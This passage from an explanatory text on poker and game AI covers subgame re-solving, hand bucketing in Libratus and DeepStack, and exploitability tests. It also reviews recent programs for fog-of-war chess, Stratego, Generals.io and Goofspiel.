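2. When play reaches a smaller part of the game, calculate how much the opponent could earn there against the blueprint with each possible hand.
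3. Build a new game in which the opponent receives a random hand and can either take that amount at once or play on.
4. Solve the new game in more detail than the blueprint, and use the result.

The opponent never gets less than the offered payoff. The player can always keep the opponent from getting more by following the blueprint, so the new strategy is no more exploitable than the old one.

Suppose player 2's blueprint in Coin Toss guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and forfeits otherwise. Playing on is then worth $0 to player 1 with heads and $0.50 with tails. Player 2 can improve on this by never forfeiting and guessing heads between 50% and 75% of the time, which holds player 1 to those amounts or less. A variant called maxmargin picks 62.5%, the rate that makes the smaller of the two reductions in player 1's payoff as large as possible.

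| Player 2's play | Player 1's best average |
|---|---|
| blueprint | $0.50 |
| unsafe: always guess heads | $0.75 |
| maxmargin: guess heads 62.5% of the time | $0.375 |
| equilibrium: guess heads 25% of the time | $0 |

Maxmargin cannot reach the equilibrium because a 25% rate would let player 1 earn $0.50 by playing on with heads, more than the payment of $0. But player 1 could have earned the same $0.50 by selling. Brown and Sandholm's improved version, reach subgame solving, takes this into account. It must do so cautiously, because the program will also re-solve the other branches if play goes there, which changes their values.

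Researchers still build on these constructions. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) describes both and states the same guarantee, that the new strategy is no more exploitable than the blueprint.

### Where Libratus and DeepStack still grouped hands

Libratus used buckets in its blueprint but re-solved the later rounds during play without merging any hands. The blueprint grouped 55 million kinds of hand on the turn into 2.5 million buckets, about 22 per bucket, and 2.4 billion on the river into 1.25 million, about 1,900 per bucket (Brown and Sandholm, 2017).

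Those buckets still influenced play, because the payments in step 3 came from the blueprint. Libratus also mostly played the first two rounds directly from the blueprint, and the solver had computed that part with hands merged in the later rounds. Brown and Sandholm prove a limit on the first effect. If the estimated payments are off by at most Δ, re-solving gives a strategy whose exploitability is at most 2Δ above the lowest that re-solving those parts could achieve. Merging therefore does harm in this way only to the extent that it distorts the estimates.

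DeepStack (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) re-solves at every decision instead of using a blueprint, and discards the strategy after each action. Between decisions it keeps only the probability that it would have reached this point with each of its own hands, and a limit on what the opponent could earn with each possible hand. After its own action, it updates both from the latest solution. After a new public card, it removes the hands that have become impossible and looks up the opponent's limits for that card. It changes nothing after the opponent acts, so it never has to round an unexpected bet to a prepared size.

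Re-solving to the end of the game is too slow in the early rounds. DeepStack therefore looks ahead only to the end of the current round, and a neural network estimates what each hand is worth after that. The network needs both players' probabilities for every hand as input, because a hand's value depends on what the opponent is likely to hold. Moravčík and colleagues trained it on 10 million random situations on the turn and 1 million on the flop. They prove that exploitability falls towards zero as the network's errors shrink and the solver runs longer. The proof does not cover DeepStack as it played, because the program considered only a few bet sizes so that it could act within seconds.

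DeepStack kept every hand separate when choosing its own action, but it grouped hands in two other places. It sorted hands into 1,000 clusters, using k-means and earth mover's distance, and gave its flop and turn networks each player's probability of holding a hand in each cluster. Moving probability from one hand to another in the same cluster therefore doesn't change the network's input. DeepStack also grouped river hands when it looked ahead from the turn. On the river, it solved the rest of the game without grouping hands.

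### How much the grouping cost

A method called local best response gives a lower bound on exploitability in no-limit hold'em. The responder knows the program's strategy, works out which hands the program may have, and picks the action that would earn the most if nobody bet again. Moravčík and colleagues ran it against DeepStack, three competition programs that merged both hands and bets, and a program called Full Cards, which merged no hands but whose betting model included only pot-sized and all-in bets. The table gives the responder's winnings in mbb/g.

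| Bets the responder could make | Hyperborean (2014) | Slumbot (2016) | Act1 (2016) | Full Cards | DeepStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 721 | 522 | 407 | −424 | −428 |
| pot-sized or all-in, last two rounds | 3,852 | 4,020 | 2,597 | −536 | −383 |
| 56 sizes, last two rounds | 4,675 | 3,763 | 3,302 | 2,403 | −775 |
| 56 sizes, flop only | 983 | 1,227 | 847 | 1,008 | −602 |

Whenever the responder could bet, each of the three competition programs lost more to it than the 750 mbb/g they would have lost by folding every hand. The first two rows suggest that merging hands weakened the programs considerably, because the responder beat every program that merged hands and lost to Full Cards. However, the comparison is confounded, because Full Cards played with stacks of 100 big blinds, half the size used in the competition, and the programs also differed in their bet sizes and solvers.

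In the last two rows, the responder could bet amounts that Full Cards had to round, and the responder won heavily. Keeping every hand separate therefore does little to protect a program that misreads bet sizes. Full Cards also needed almost 2 terabytes of memory and about 14 processor-years, even with the smaller stacks.

The responder lost to DeepStack in every row, but one that planned further ahead might find weaknesses.

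### Does a neural network merge states?

A neural network can also choose actions directly, with no solver and no buckets. It receives a description of the information state and returns a probability for each action. It can respond differently to any two states whose descriptions differ, so it does not merge states in the sense defined earlier.

But a network has far fewer weights than a large game has information states, and training it on one state also changes its response to similar ones. This resembles Embedding CFR, where hands share advisors to different degrees, except that with a network the designer does not control which states share what. A network can lose a distinction because the description leaves it out or because it rarely mattered in the training games.

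The sharing also makes learning possible. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) trained networks for 10 million steps on five games, one of which has 27.3 million information states. Even if every step had visited a new state, training would have covered at most 37% of that game's states.

Rudolph and colleagues wanted to know whether simple policy-gradient methods work in such games. These methods have a network play against itself and adjust its weights so that actions with good results become more likely. Many researchers thought this would fail with hidden information, because players who keep adapting to each other can cycle through strategies without settling, as in rock-paper-scissors. These researchers had developed more elaborate methods based on CFR and on repeated best responses.

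The test covered versions of liar's dice, tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex with 6 to 27 million information states, small enough to compute exploitability exactly. Across 7,000 training runs, three ordinary policy-gradient methods did at least as well as the four alternatives. All three reward some randomness and limit how much each update can change the strategy, which probably helps prevent the circling. Rudolph and colleagues warn that four of the five games are alike, that they tested only one version of each alternative, and that longer training might change the ranking.

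Exploitability combines all of a network's faults into one number, so the test doesn't show which states the networks failed to separate. A designer who uses buckets can list the hands that share a strategy, but one who uses a network would have to pick pairs of states that call for different play, such as a weak hand with a blocker and one without, and compare the probabilities the network gives each action.

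### Programs without buckets in 2025 and 2026

Several recent programs have beaten top players in games with much more hidden information than poker. One of these games is fog-of-war chess, in which players see only the squares their own pieces can move to. Zhang and Sandholm (2025) describe a program for it, Obscuro, in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*.

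In two-player hold'em, at most 1.6 million pairs of private hands are possible given the cards on the table, and a program can store a value for each. In fog-of-war chess, a million positions are often consistent with what a player has seen. Re-solving would also need every position the opponent might think possible, every position the opponent might think the player thinks possible, and so on, for a total that can reach 10¹⁸ positions.

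Obscuro keeps a list of all the positions that fit what it has seen, but reasons about a random sample of at most a few hundred. It also drops positions from its earlier calculations if it knows that the opponent knows it has ruled them out. It then solves the resulting small game, extends it where play is likely to go, and repeats until its time runs out. An ordinary chess engine estimates the value of the positions where the small game stops.

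Obscuro thus omits positions instead of merging them. Zhang and Sandholm say that this is not always sound in theory, because an omitted position may affect which move is best, but that it often works in practice. Obscuro beat the top-ranked human player 16 games to 4 while running on ordinary consumer hardware.

In Stratego, a board game in which players cannot see the ranks of each other's pieces, a program called Ataraxos beat the most decorated human player by a large margin. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) attributes the win to combining self-play learning with search during games. The same approach beat three world champions at Barrage Stratego, a shorter version of the game.

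Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network to play an online strategy game with a plain policy-gradient method that rewarded it only for winning or losing. After seven days of training on four graphics processors, the network beat the two strongest human players, 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18.

These results establish that programs can play such games extremely well without buckets, though like the poker matches they leave the programs' exploitability unknown.

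### Where programs still merge

Kubíček and Lisý still merge states in Goofspiel, the bidding game described in the previous section, because otherwise their program could not look ahead at all. Some decisions in their largest games are compatible with more than 10¹⁸ hidden states. Their program allows each player at most *L* groups, so the look-ahead starts from at most *L*² pairs of groups, and doubling *L* quadruples the work.

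SePoT, an earlier program, looks ahead without merging, but only when the remaining game is small enough. In 13-card Goofspiel it won 52% of games against the same kind of learned strategy that Kubíček and Lisý's program beat 58% to 61% of the time. Kubíček and Lisý think SePoT rarely looked ahead in those games. The two programs did not play each other, so this is only indirect evidence that looking ahead coarsely is better than not looking ahead.

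With five cards, 30 groups are enough to give every information state its own group. Even then the strategy was slightly exploitable, mainly because the network mispredicted the rewards, so a learned model can weaken a strategy even when it merges no information states.

Merging also remains useful in larger forms of poker. In Omaha, each player has about 204 times as many possible private hands as in hold'em, and a program has to update all of them at every step of a solution. Another reason to merge, given by Li and Huang, is that buckets group strategically similar situations. A person can study these groups more easily than the weights of a network.
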